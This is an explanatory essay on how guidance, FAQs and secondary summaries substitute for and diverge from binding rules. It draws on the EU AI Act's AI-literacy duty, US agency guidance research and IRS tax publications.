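# How informal regulator statements and secondary summaries come to substitute for binding AI rules

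## Binding rules and the texts that explain them

Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to nearly every organisation that builds or uses AI in the EU. It requires providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work, to take measures to support the "AI literacy" of their staff and of anyone else who operates AI on their behalf. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, and the EU rewrote it in July 2026.

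A manager who wants to know what to do about Article 4 will find far more text around it than in it:

- The article itself. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that each member state appoints to police the Act, enforce it, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page.
- Recital 20, a paragraph in the Act's preamble in which the legislators set out why literacy matters.
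- A set of questions and answers, the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, which the Commission's AI Office published in May 2025. The AI Office does not itself enforce Article 4.
- Law firm alerts. In DLA Piper's *AI Literacy* (2025), clients read that literacy is "mandatory and enforceable". Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) sets the article, the recital and the Q&A side by side.
- Vendor checklists, such as Compliance Kit's *What is AI Literacy (Article 4 EU AI Act)?*, with a list of "mandatory content", a quiz and a certificate.

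An authority can enforce only the article. Departing from the Q&A or skipping the quiz does not in itself break the law, although a company that ignores every explanation may end up breaching the article.

A binding rule is a text that creates legal duties by itself. An informal statement is a non-binding text or remark by a public authority about a rule, such as a guideline, FAQ, press release or speech. Guidance is an informal statement that explains how an authority interprets a rule or plans to enforce it. Lawyers also use the looser term "soft law" for texts that influence conduct without binding anyone. A secondary summary comes from someone other than the authority, such as a law firm, a newspaper, a vendor or the maker of an online compliance checker.

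Demand for such texts arises partly because the rules are brief. The original Article 4 required a "sufficient" level of literacy. The think tank interface pointed out in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* that the Act did not specify what counted as sufficient, and that the Commission chose not to supply a more specific definition. Someone therefore has to decide what is sufficient before a training manager can book a course.

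### The AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview: banned practices such as social scoring; high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers; systems that mainly raise transparency problems, such as chatbots that users could mistake for people; and systems with little or no risk. Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products. Providers of the most capable models have extra safety duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm, and the AI Office supervises them. The EU has already amended the Act once, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, which took effect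 on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, softened Article 4 and added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground to process such data, must tell people what it does with them, and must respect rights such as access and erasure. National data protection authorities can impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They also sit on the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidelines. The GDPR applies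 to AI developers whenever they train or run systems on personal data, and the AI Act leaves it intact with narrow exceptions. Courts have had years longer to interpret the GDPR than the AI Act, so its case law is better evidence of how judges treat official interpretations.

### The layers in the European Union

The treaties between the member states are at the top of EU law, and the acts of the EU institutions rank below them. EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law* lists the five kinds of act named in Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union: regulations, directives and decisions, which are binding, and recommendations and opinions, which are not. A regulation, such as the AI Act or the GDPR, binds in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Types of EU law* explains that a directive requires member states to achieve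 a result through their own laws.

Every EU regulation opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators give their reasons, as the treaty requires. Recitals are easy to mistake for law because they appear in the same document as the articles and often read more clearly. The European Court of Justice addressed the limits of their force in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005). A German company had exported cheese to Yugoslavia in 1990 and collected an export refund. Customs later demanded the money back on the ground that the cheese was for processing, and the German court hearing the case pointed to a recital that tied the level of the refund to products "intended for direct consumption". The Court of Justice held that recitals have no binding legal force and cannot be used to depart from the articles or to read them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. The exporter could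 therefore qualify for the refund if its cheese fitted one of the product codes in the regulation's annex. Where an article is ambiguous, judges do look to the recitals for its purpose.

The Commission can also make binding law, within limits that Parliament and the Council set. It can adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend non-essential parts of a regulation, and implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying one. A committee of member state representatives checks draft implementing acts. For example, under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may adopt implementing acts that set common specifications for high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

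Companies do not have to follow harmonised standards, but these standards can have a legal effect that guidelines and FAQs lack. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European standardisation bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission monitors the drafting. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, once the Official Journal publishes a reference to a standard, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the company as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

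Guidelines are the Commission's own reading of the law. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write them on several subjects, and Article 99 requires member states to take them into account when they lay down penalties, but the guidelines bind neither companies nor courts. Paragraph 7 of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can ultimately give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. DLA Piper (2026) reports the same position for the transparency guidelines that the Commission published on 20 July 2026.

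The Commission approved and published the content of the transparency guidelines before formally adopting them. The duties they explain were to apply from 2 August 2026, and translation into all the EU's languages would take longer. The guidelines would be "applicable" only from their formal adoption, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Companies preparing for a binding deadline therefore worked from a text that had not yet been adopted even as guidance.

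A code of practice is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Providers that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. FAQs have the least formal standing. The AI Office can revise them at any time, and it has said it will keep updating its answers on AI literacy. It has also collected more than 40 examples of company AI literacy programmes in a public repository, but warns that copying them does not automatically create a presumption of compliance.

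A measure's legal force can depend on more than its label. *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review* (Arnull, 2018) describes a case in which the EU's General Court held that the title "recommendation" does not automatically shield a measure from challenge, because judges must also examine its substance, its context and the intention behind it. Ordinary guidelines and FAQs, however, still rank below binding rules. When a national court is unsure what an EU rule means, it can refer the question to the Court of Justice, as the German court did in the cheese case, and the Court's answer prevails over anything the Commission has published.

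### The layers in the United States

American law has a similar hierarchy. Congress passes statutes, and a statute may authorise a federal agency to make rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, responds to the significant ones and then issues the final rule. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. A valid rule made this way binds people much as a statute does.

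The same Act exempts interpretive rules and policy statements from notice and comment. In an interpretive rule, an agency states how it reads a statute or an existing regulation. In a policy statement, it announces how it plans to use its discretion, such as which violations it will pursue first. Neither creates new duties, though many readers assume an interpretive rule does because of its name. A press release has no standing in the procedure, even when it announces a binding rule.

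Americans usually call the non-binding texts guidance. Paul Ray, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, gave a working definition in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 183*, a June 2021 panel discussion: "an agency statement of policy or legal interpretation that lacks force of law". Ray explained that guidance cannot itself create an obligation, but courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its regulations, and when they do, guidance can change what a binding text means in practice. Nobody knows how much guidance exists. The Department of Labor alone had some 8,500 guidance documents on its website at the time, apparently after withdrawing several thousand.

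An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. Executive Order 13891, which President Trump issued in 2019, is typical. It directed agencies to put their guidance on searchable websites and to adopt procedures for issuing more. It required nothing of private companies, and President Biden revoked it on taking office. An order binds private firms only where a statute gives the President or an agency the power to bind them, as some statutes on national emergencies and defence production do. Otherwise, a company's duties change only if an agency carries out the order by adopting a binding rule. Courts make the final decision on what a statute, rule or order means, whatever the White House or an agency has published about it.

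### Substitution and divergence

Substitution occurs when people decide what to do from an informal statement or a secondary summary instead of consulting the binding rule. Divergence occurs when such a text's account of the rule differs from the rule's content. Either can occur without the other. On 28 July 2026, the day after the AI Omnibus took effect, the German learning platform KI-Campus published *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary of the new Article 4. It correctly states that providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any individual's level of competence. A personnel manager who read only that page would have substituted the summary for the regulation without harm.

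Some differences between a summary and the law are harmless. The Commission's overview of the AI Act counts nine prohibited practices. The original Act listed eight, and the Omnibus added two lettered points, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The overview combines these two into one entry, which doesn't change anyone's duties.

When a summary differs from the law in a way that matters, it can overstate or understate what the law requires. Compliance Kit lists "mandatory content" that includes the AI Act's structure, risk classes and banned practices, and attributes it to the European Commission's Q&A of May 2025. The Commission did set out minimum steps in that Q&A, but it disclaimed strict requirements and wrote that organisations need no certificate. A small firm that mistakes the checklist for the law will buy more training than the law requires. RegImpact's *AI Literacy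 Programs in Europe* (2025) instead understates the law, saying that Article 4 merely "encourages" training and is not "a hard compliance mandate with fines". Article 4 uses the word "shall", and the Commission said that national authorities could impose penalties under national law. A firm that trusted this summary might do nothing to comply.

Summaries can also misstate the status of a text. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines*, a vendor page for Irish developers, presents the Commission's May 2026 draft as the "first binding guidelines" on transparency. Neither that draft nor the final version is binding.

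A summary can make a rule look both weaker and stricter than it is. On the European Commission's *Article 4* page, a short summary stood above the original article, with a note that such summaries are not legally binding. The article required organisations to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy. The summary changed "shall" to "should", which makes the duty look optional, and omitted "to their best extent", which makes it look stricter to anyone who still reads it as a duty. Even the legislators dropped this qualifier. Recital 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) described the old Article 4 as an obligation "to ensure AI literacy", then explained that so stringent a duty did not suit every organisation.

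Sensible guidance can also be mistaken for a binding rule. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, quotes the new Article 4 in full in its guidance, *AI literacy*. In the guidance's opening list, the regulator says organisations "should" document their measures. Article 4 contains no duty to keep records, and the regulator later presents record-keeping as a recommendation, since a company may one day need to prove what it did. A reader who stops at the opening list could easily think documentation is legally required.

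A summary can also become wrong when the rule it describes changes. In May 2025 DLA Piper told clients that organisations must ensure that their staff have adequate AI literacy. That was a fair, if slightly strict, account of the article then in force. Since 27 July 2026 organisations have only had to support the development of that literacy, so anyone who still relies on the alert is following a standard that the EU has withdrawn.

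## Why companies follow statements that do not bind them

Many companies treat guidance as if it were law, although it does not bind them. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) examines why, drawing on interviews with 135 people involved. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, conducted the interviews between September 2016 and July 2017 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. Earlier interview studies of guidance had each covered a single area of regulation, but his covered eight: the environment, food and drugs, workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, health care and banking.

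He found his interviewees by chain referral, starting with the Conference's contacts in the agencies and its members outside government. He asked them who had experience with guidance, interviewed those people, and asked them for more names. He pursued referrals furthest for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and experts on these two agencies made up almost half the sample. About a quarter of the interviewees were serving career officials, almost half worked in industry, and about a fifth came from NGOs and unions. Of the 100 people outside the agencies, 58 were former officials. Most conversations lasted 60 to 90 minutes and had no fixed list of questions.

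Parrillo concludes that companies often have no practical choice but to follow guidance unless the agency excuses them individually. But the pressure varies widely between industries, and he attributes most of it to how Congress designed each regulatory scheme. He identifies four incentives to follow guidance: the need for advance approval, a continuing relationship with the regulator, compliance staff inside the firm, and the cost of an enforcement case.

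### The four incentives

Drug makers need the FDA's approval before they can sell a product, and they spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on the studies behind an application. The FDA publishes guidance on how to design those studies. A former senior official gave two rules for winning approval: "first, find out what FDA wants", and then "do it and don't argue". According to a trade association official, companies seeking approval almost always follow even draft guidance, because it shows the agency's latest thinking. Officials at Public Citizen, a group outside the industry that monitors the FDA critically, agreed that the agency has high leverage before approval and much less afterwards.

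The pressure to follow a non-binding statement depends on how badly the company needs the agency's permission, how uncertain the outcome is, how much a second application would cost, and how long the agency can delay. Car makers cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a delay of a year or two is enough for a competitor to get ahead, so they do what the certifying office asks. A pulp mill renewing its air permit can argue with the same agency because its old permit stays valid until the new one arrives.

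Banks follow guidance mainly to stay on good terms with their examiners. A bank often answers to several agencies, each of which examines it every one to three years and can inspect its documents and question its staff. The rules are so complicated that no bank complies with all of them all the time. A bank therefore wants the examiner to treat any lapse as an honest mistake, and following guidance helps earn that trust. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance". In one case, an examiner faulted a bank by citing an article he had written in the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank did not want to fight.

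This deference has limits. A researcher who had worked in consumer finance thought that a bank might antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth $100 million, but not over one worth $10 million or $20 million. Many products that would help poorer customers are worth the smaller amounts, so cautious guidance can block them. Several people who deal with the FDA also thought the fear of retaliation was exaggerated, but a company that fears retaliation will act on that fear even if it is unfounded.

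In large firms, the people who handle guidance are often not lawyers. Drug and device companies have regulatory affairs departments, whose staff mostly trained in science or engineering. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA attorney who heads a law firm's FDA practice, said that these departments regard guidance as "the law" and a disagreement with the agency as "failure". Banks and health-care companies employ compliance officers, a profession that grew after federal sentencing guidelines encouraged compliance programmes in 1991. An attorney who lectured to a group of compliance officers said they were surprised that anyone would ask whether an agency had followed the right procedure in adopting a policy. Small medical practices have no such staff, but many hire billing companies that learn Medicare's guidance and follow it. Parrillo notes that there is little public data on compliance officers'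 influence. Where they have a lot, their habits may contribute to what Lauren Edelman calls legal endogeneity, in which companies' own practices come to define compliance.

The fourth incentive is that an enforcement case harms a company even if the company wins. Adam Kushner, who once ran the EPA's civil enforcement, said that disruption gave him more leverage over companies than legal bills did, because a refinery's top environmental and safety manager would have to work on the litigation instead of the refinery. A former official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, called the start of an investigation "a disaster from the word 'go'". Research on share prices supports this for some types of case. In accounting fraud cases, which harm a company's own investors, the company's market value falls by about seven times the eventual penalties and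 damages. In environmental cases the fall roughly matches those costs, so bad publicity seems to add no further loss.

American scholars had argued heatedly about how far courts should defer to an agency's reading of the law, but only four of the 135 interviewees gave that deference as a reason to follow guidance.

The interviews suggest that companies follow guidance less where these incentives are weak, as we would expect if the incentives explain why companies follow it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, approves nothing in advance. It has so few inspectors that it could visit the average employer only about once a century, and its fines are often between $3,000 and $5,000. A former OSHA manager said that the average construction company or manufacturer follows its guidance "not at all", although very large companies do. The Federal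 Trade Commission had similar trouble with debt-settlement scams. It sued about 25 operators but had to prove each violation separately, and the scams stopped only after it adopted a binding rule. These examples come from the same interviews as the theory, so they do not test it independently.

### Why officials apply guidance rigidly

An agency that issues guidance, rather than a rule, is supposed to listen to a company that wants to do something else. The legal scholar Robert Anthony argued in an influential 1992 article that agencies often meant to bind companies through guidance while pretending otherwise. Parrillo agrees with him about the effect but not the intent. *Understanding and Addressing Controversies About Agency Guidance* (2018), The Regulatory Review's summary of Parrillo's study, says coercion is far more often "institution-level behavior that nobody fully intends".

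Much of the rigidity starts with the companies themselves. When an agency grants one firm an exception, that firm's competitors complain. Klasmeier heard far more complaints that FDA reviewers had ignored guidance than that they had followed it too closely. Kushner used to tell companies that the EPA's penalty policy, even if they found it arbitrary, at least offered everyone "equal arbitrariness". Congress and the press may suspect a favour behind any exception, and each exception brings requests for more. A former manager in the Medicare programme said its career staff believed that "saying 'no' to everybody is fair".

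An agency could meet these concerns by publishing its reasons for each exception and applying them to similar cases, an approach Parrillo calls principled flexibility. But every request for an exception takes staff time, and many agencies require a senior official to sign off. Senior officials hesitate to overrule staff they need to keep, and many of those staff do not understand the difference between guidance and a rule. A former FDA lawyer recalled having to remind colleagues of the difference about twice a month, even though FDA guidance carries a notice that it is not binding.

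Some officials refuse to make exceptions to guidance simply because they think it is right. Parrillo considers this the most problematic reason, since an agency that wants to settle a question should adopt a binding rule. This reason came up in several interviews, but not many.

One objection is that senior officials know companies will follow guidance, and may choose it because it takes fewer resources to issue than a rule and works nearly as well. Parrillo accepts that most of them probably know. He replies that if this knowledge made guidance improper, many and perhaps most agencies could never issue any. This answers the accusation of bad faith well, but it does not help companies much, because a firm that has to follow guidance has lost its chance to comment on a rule, whatever the officials intended.

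### Limits of an interview study

Chain referral is a good way to find people with inside knowledge, but it does not produce a representative sample. Parker and Scott (2019) report in *Snowball Sampling* that critics usually fault the method for selection bias and results that may not generalise. Here the chain started with people close to a government advisory body and led to many former officials, so it was unlikely to reach a small firm that had never dealt with an agency. Many interviewees also described other people's behaviour, as when lawyers spoke about their clients.

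Edward Rubin, who reviewed the study favourably for Jotwell in 2022, accepts that interviews cannot show how common a practice is, but he finds it convincing when several people with decades of experience call something widespread. The interviews do seem to be good evidence that the four incentives exist, since people on different sides described them in similar terms, but they give no way to rank the incentives by importance.

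Parrillo's study is also limited in scope, as Levin notes in *The Binding Effect of Interpretive Rules*, though he expects it to remain the definitive work on these practical pressures. It covers guidance that is supposed to be non-binding. American courts disagree about whether interpretive rules belong in that category, and most of the cases let an agency apply them as strictly as a regulation.

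All of the evidence is American and older than the AI Act. If the same incentives operate in Europe, guidance from the AI Office should strongly influence the few companies whose most capable models it supervises, much as examiners' guidance influences banks. Guidance on AI literacy should have less effect, because no authority can inspect every organisation that Article 4 covers. These are predictions from the theory, and the interviews do not test them.

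### A simple decision model

An executive at a drug manufacturer told Parrillo how her company decides whether to follow guidance on matters of enforcement. It weighs the benefits of ignoring the guidance, and the strength of its legal position, against the probability of enforcement times the damage to the business. A short formula captures most of this reasoning. It needs five quantities:

- c is the extra cost of following the statement, beyond what the binding rule requires.
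- p is the chance that ignoring the statement leads to an inquiry.
- i is what the inquiry costs the firm even if it wins, including management time and bad publicity.
- q is the chance that a court sides with the regulator.
- f is the fine.

A firm that ignores the statement pays i if there is an inquiry, and pays f as well if it then loses in court. Its expected cost is therefore p(i + qf). A firm that looks only at expected cost will follow the statement when

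c < p(i + qf).

In an invented example, following a regulator's reading of the law would cost a firm €60,000. Ignoring it would carry a 10 per cent chance of an inquiry costing €1 million, an expected cost of €100,000. The firm therefore follows the reading, even though its lawyers are certain that the regulator would lose in court. The size of the fine makes no difference, because the firm would never have to pay it. With the other figures unchanged, the firm would ignore the reading only if the chance of an inquiry were below 6 per cent, or if an inquiry cost less than €600,000.

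The result also helps explain why a mistaken reading can survive for years, because if every firm obeys, no court hears the case. Suppose 100 firms are in the position just described. Together they spend €6 million on following the reading, while one of them could have it overturned for €1 million. That firm would pay the whole bill, and the other 99 would benefit for free. Baruch Fellner, a lawyer who has led major challenges to OSHA's policies, described this free-rider problem. Trade associations found it hard to get their members to pay, and a challenge often depended on a few companies or on the initiative of outside lawyers.

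The other three incentives fit the same formula. Where a company needs approval in advance, the agency examines every application, so p is close to 100 per cent and i includes the cost of delay. A continuing relationship raises i, because an annoyed examiner may scrutinise the rest of the business more closely. Compliance staff may give c too little weight, because another department usually pays it, while they have to handle any inquiry themselves.

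The model assumes that following the statement removes the risk of an inquiry altogether. If it only reduces the risk, p should be the size of the reduction. The model also ignores settlements and treats firms as indifferent to risk, whereas a hospital that could lose its access to Medicare, and close as a result, will pay far more than the expected cost to avoid a case. Firms also rarely know p or q with any precision. The formula is more useful for seeing whether a change makes firms more or less likely to follow the statement than for predicting what a particular firm will do.

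### When a regulator promises leniency

The same calculation applies to a binding duty, except that the regulator would now probably win in court. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a duty costs €60,000 to meet, and that an inquiry costs €1 million and is certain to end in a €2 million fine. With a 10 per cent chance of an inquiry, ignoring the duty has an expected cost of €300,000, so the firm complies. Then the regulator announces that the duty is a low priority, and the chance of an inquiry falls to 1 per cent. The expected cost drops to €30,000, and the firm saves money by no longer complying. The duty is still law, but it has become optional in practice. This can happen when an agency announces that it will not enforce a rule, as the US Commerce Department did with the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025.

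A senior environmental lawyer at a Fortune 100 company told Parrillo about notices in which the EPA called a matter a low priority. The lawyer disliked them because they made it impossible to tell the company that "rules are rules". Other companies read such a notice as permission to stop complying, and a company that kept complying had a cost its competitors no longer had. At meetings, compliance staff from large companies were split about evenly on whether such notices were desirable.

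Companies can often rely on a promise of leniency that has little legal force. In a no-action letter, SEC staff tell a company that they will not recommend enforcement over a particular transaction. The SEC seems never to have proceeded against a recipient who relied on such a letter in good faith. But a promise from one regulator does not bind everyone who can bring a case. In American health care, for example, private whistleblowers can sue over false claims to Medicare, so a company still faces some legal risk even when an agency has no interest in pursuing it.

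Leniency can harm the people a duty protects, and they are rarely present when an agency decides an individual case. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court struck down FDA guidance that set levels of food contamination below which the agency would not act. The court held that the FDA had bound itself without letting the public comment. Agencies have often responded to such rulings by adding stronger disclaimers to their guidance, which do little for consumers who do not know a case exists. Parrillo suggests that agencies consult groups representing those consumers while drafting the guidance.

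### Governing by guidance: the arguments

Part of the case for guidance is that agencies would often decide case by case without it. Parrillo (2018) told Congress in *Shining Light on the Federal Regulatory Process* that a binding rule takes so much time and staff that an agency can adopt only a few. If the agency could not issue guidance on everything else, companies would often learn its views only when it refused an application or opened an investigation. A drug company executive saw the argument for formal rules in the abstract, but preferred guidance to having to "wait twenty years" for a rule.

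Published guidance also treats companies more equally than private advice does. A former SEC official recalled spending 30 hours a week answering questions by telephone. Different staff gave different answers, and companies that did not call got no answer. Seidenfeld's *The Problem with Agency Guidance* lists consistency, accountability and advance notice among the benefits of guidance.

Many companies ask for guidance, and small ones may need it most. Agencies can write it in plainer language than a binding rule, which helps firms without a lawyer. A former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission described small makers of phone apps who wanted to obey the law but did not know what it was. He thought outreach would do more for them than enforcement. People also ask how the law applies to their own circumstances, and the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Individualized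 guidance in the federal bureaucracy* describes such requests in fields from tax to immigration.

The main objection to guidance is that it lets agencies make policy without notice and comment, the procedure Congress set for binding rules. Yackee points out that agencies have no uniform process for guidance, no common way of consulting the public and no archive of past policies. The FDA adopted a rule on prescribing information in 2006 and quickly followed it with about twenty guidance documents. Companies had to follow these documents to get their drugs approved, and according to Klasmeier, many people saw them as an "end run" around the rule the White House had cleared.

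The US Justice Department took up this criticism in two memoranda (Democracy Forward, 2021). In November 2017, it stated that guidance could not replace rulemaking or impose requirements on anyone outside the executive branch. In January 2018, it added that failure to follow guidance should not count as evidence that a company had broken the law.

In the model, the second memorandum lowers q, the regulator's chance of winning. This helps a company that fears losing in court, but not one that expects to win and obeys because it cannot afford the inquiry. Disclaimers have the same weakness. A cheaper way to challenge an interpretation would help more, as would an agency that readily grants exceptions and publishes its reasons.

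If agencies had to complete a full rulemaking for every policy, they would publish less of their thinking. One compromise is to invite comments on draft guidance, but this also takes time and staff, so agencies have to choose where to do it. The criticism that agencies use guidance to evade procedure is strongest for guidance on drug approvals, which companies cannot realistically ignore, and weakest for OSHA's advice to small builders, most of whom already ignore it.

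## How plain-language summaries and compliance checkers change a rule

The pressure to follow guidance matters more because guidance often doesn't match the rule behind it. Some of the best evidence of this comes from American tax law, which nearly every adult has to apply but few read. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explains the law through free publications, answers to frequently asked questions and an online question-and-answer tool. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) examined how the publications describe the law and introduced the term "simplexity" to legal scholarship to name what they found.

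Simplexity occurs when a government explains a complex law clearly and simply without pointing out the complexity or removing it. Simplification would change the law itself, for example by repealing a condition, whereas simplexity leaves the conditions in force but hides them from the reader.

### Three changes, with examples from tax

Osofsky (2016), in *Smart Takes*, a short account of the research, lists three things that happen to the law in IRS publications.

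The IRS sometimes presents contested law as settled. American courts have disagreed about whether a patient can deduct the cost of a trip taken for health reasons. *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) describes a 1954 case in which the Tax Court allowed a couple to deduct trips to Florida that their physicians had prescribed for the sunlight, although one of them saw no doctor there. In 1949 the same court had refused a deduction for trips to the seashore and Arizona that a cardiologist had recommended. The outcome depends heavily on the facts, but an IRS publication requires a trip to be primarily for "receiving medical services" and excludes a mere change of environment, even if a doctor advises it. A reader could easily conclude that a trip without medical appointments never qualifies.

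The IRS also leaves out exceptions. The tax code generally excludes cosmetic procedures from medical expenses, but makes an exception for those needed to correct a deformity caused by an accident, a birth defect or a disfiguring disease. The IRS says in its online tool that teeth whitening is not deductible, without mentioning the exception. That exception might cover whitening for a cancer patient whose teeth were discoloured by chemotherapy, though experts are unsure.

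Finally, the IRS adds a gloss, meaning a test or detail that the law does not contain. Osofsky's example is the owner of a pizza shop whose plumbing is damaged in a flood. The owner normally spends about $3,000 a year on plumbing and pays $6,000 for this repair. If the work counts as an "improvement", the owner must capitalise the cost, which generally means spreading the deduction over several years instead of taking it at once. The regulation and the publication explain improvements very differently:

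| | Treasury regulation (binding) | IRS publication (informal) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "a taxpayer generally must capitalize the related amounts" paid to improve a "unit of property", subject to exceptions in three other provisions | "Improvements are generally major expenditures", followed by examples such as a new roof and new plumbing |
| What the owner will probably ask | Did this work improve the property, as the regulation defines it? | Was this a large bill? |
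| Result for the $6,000 repair | Possibly deductible at once | Apparently not deductible at once |

The regulations contain no "major expenditure" test, and some of their examples suggest that the owner could deduct the repair. But without help, most shop owners could use only the publication.

An agency can hardly avoid some of this. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to explain themselves in language the public can understand, but it left the tax code as complicated as before. In *Simplicity Lost*, Blank and Osofsky (2022) argue that the IRS relies on simplexity partly because Congress has not taken seriously its own promises to simplify the law. Explanations also help readers. In an experiment that Cauble cites, accounting students who received a commercial publisher's explanation of a section of the tax code answered more questions correctly, and in less time, than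 those who received the section itself.

Some IRS publications describe the law as more generous to taxpayers than it is, and others describe it as stricter. Blank and Osofsky argue in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* that people without advisers lose either way. If a publication is too generous, the IRS can contradict it in an audit. If it is too strict, a taxpayer who trusts it never claims money the law allows, while one with a good lawyer looks up the statute and claims it.

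### What readers take from a summary

Emily Cauble, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, ran an online survey in October 2023 to test whether sentences that seem misleading actually mislead people. She recruited American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of the 2,404 who completed the survey, she kept 2,191 after removing those who failed attention checks or gave careless answers.

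Each respondent read about one taxpayer with one problem:

- She wins a refrigerator in a raffle and tells the organisers to send it to a friend. She owes tax on its value, because directing a prize to someone else counts as receiving it.
- She is an aspiring model and replaces her teeth with artificial ones to look better. She cannot deduct the cost, because the procedure is cosmetic.
- She has her teeth whitened after chemotherapy discolours them. She may be able to deduct the cost.
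- She has breathing difficulties and leaves her city, on her doctor's advice, while wildfire smoke makes the air hazardous. She may be able to deduct the trip.

Cauble randomly assigned respondents to twelve groups, each of which received one of three versions of the IRS's advice on one of four problems. Some respondents read an extract from a real IRS publication. Others saw the questions and answers of the Interactive Tax Assistant, an IRS online tool that asks about a taxpayer's situation and then gives a result. The rest read an invented telephone call with an IRS employee. Cauble left the telephone groups out of the comparison of how well people understood the advice, because a real caller could have asked for clarification.

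Survey respondents said what the tax result would be, how confident they were and why. They then learned that the taxpayer had got the law wrong. Those who had read about the refrigerator or the artificial teeth predicted whether she would have to pay a penalty, and the others predicted whether she would get extra time to correct her tax return.

The table shows the share of respondents who reached the wrong answer, or a possibly wrong one where the law is uncertain. Each group had 174 to 190 people.

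| Problem | IRS publication | Automated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator prize (wrong) | 43% | 29% |
| Artificial teeth (wrong) | 47% | 91% |
| Teeth whitening (possibly wrong) | 78% | 95% |
| Trip to escape smoke (possibly wrong) | 77% | 53% |

The tool did better than the publication on two problems and worse on the other two, and all four differences were statistically significant. The differences mostly depend on whether the detail the tool hides or plays down matters to the user.

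In the refrigerator case, according to the publication, people who "refuse to accept a prize" need not count it as income. Many readers thought that sending the refrigerator to a friend was a refusal. The tool includes the same sentence, but only after a statement that the prize is taxable, so fewer people were distracted by it. In the artificial teeth case, the taxpayer needed to know the general rule against deducting cosmetic procedures, which the publication states under a separate heading. The tool omits that rule and approves the expense.

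The trip example is more complicated. The tool turns the publication's warning about doctors' advice into a question, which users see only after saying that the trip was for medical care. Some took the question to mean that a doctor's recommendation would help. Fourteen people answered yes, saw the tool's result that the trip was not deductible, and still said that it was. The tool moved respondents towards an answer that may well be right, but it did so partly by confusing them.

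Whether a tool that hides details reduces errors overall depends on what share of its users need those details. Suppose it reduces errors by 14 percentage points among users who don't need the hidden detail, as with the refrigerator, and increases them by 44 points among users who do, as with the artificial teeth. Errors then fall overall only if the second group makes up less than 14/(14 + 44), or about 24 per cent, of users. The figures come from two different tax questions, so the threshold is only an illustration. The calculation also gives every error the same weight, although a mistake that leads to a penalty is more serious than one that a taxpayer can easily correct.

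Respondents did not seem to know when they were wrong. Across the twelve groups, 53 to 75 per cent of those with a mistaken or possibly mistaken answer were very or extremely confident in it, compared with 53 to 76 per cent of those who were probably right. Blank and Osofsky had argued that automated answers are especially persuasive because they are personal, immediate and free of qualifications. Cauble found no sign that the tool made people more confident than the publication did, though people using it for their own taxes might react differently.

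Many also assumed that following official advice would protect them, although neither relief from penalties nor extra time is assured. In the refrigerator and artificial teeth cases, 41 and 48 per cent respectively expected the taxpayer to escape a penalty. In the other two cases, just over half expected her to get extra time.

Easier wording would not have prevented most of these mistakes. By one measure, the publication extracts required a US seventh- to twelfth-grade reading level, and having a university degree made no significant difference in any group. Some readers saw both the passage on artificial teeth and the one on cosmetic surgery and, much as lawyers do, decided that the more specific one should apply. One explained that there was "a section JUST for artificial teeth".

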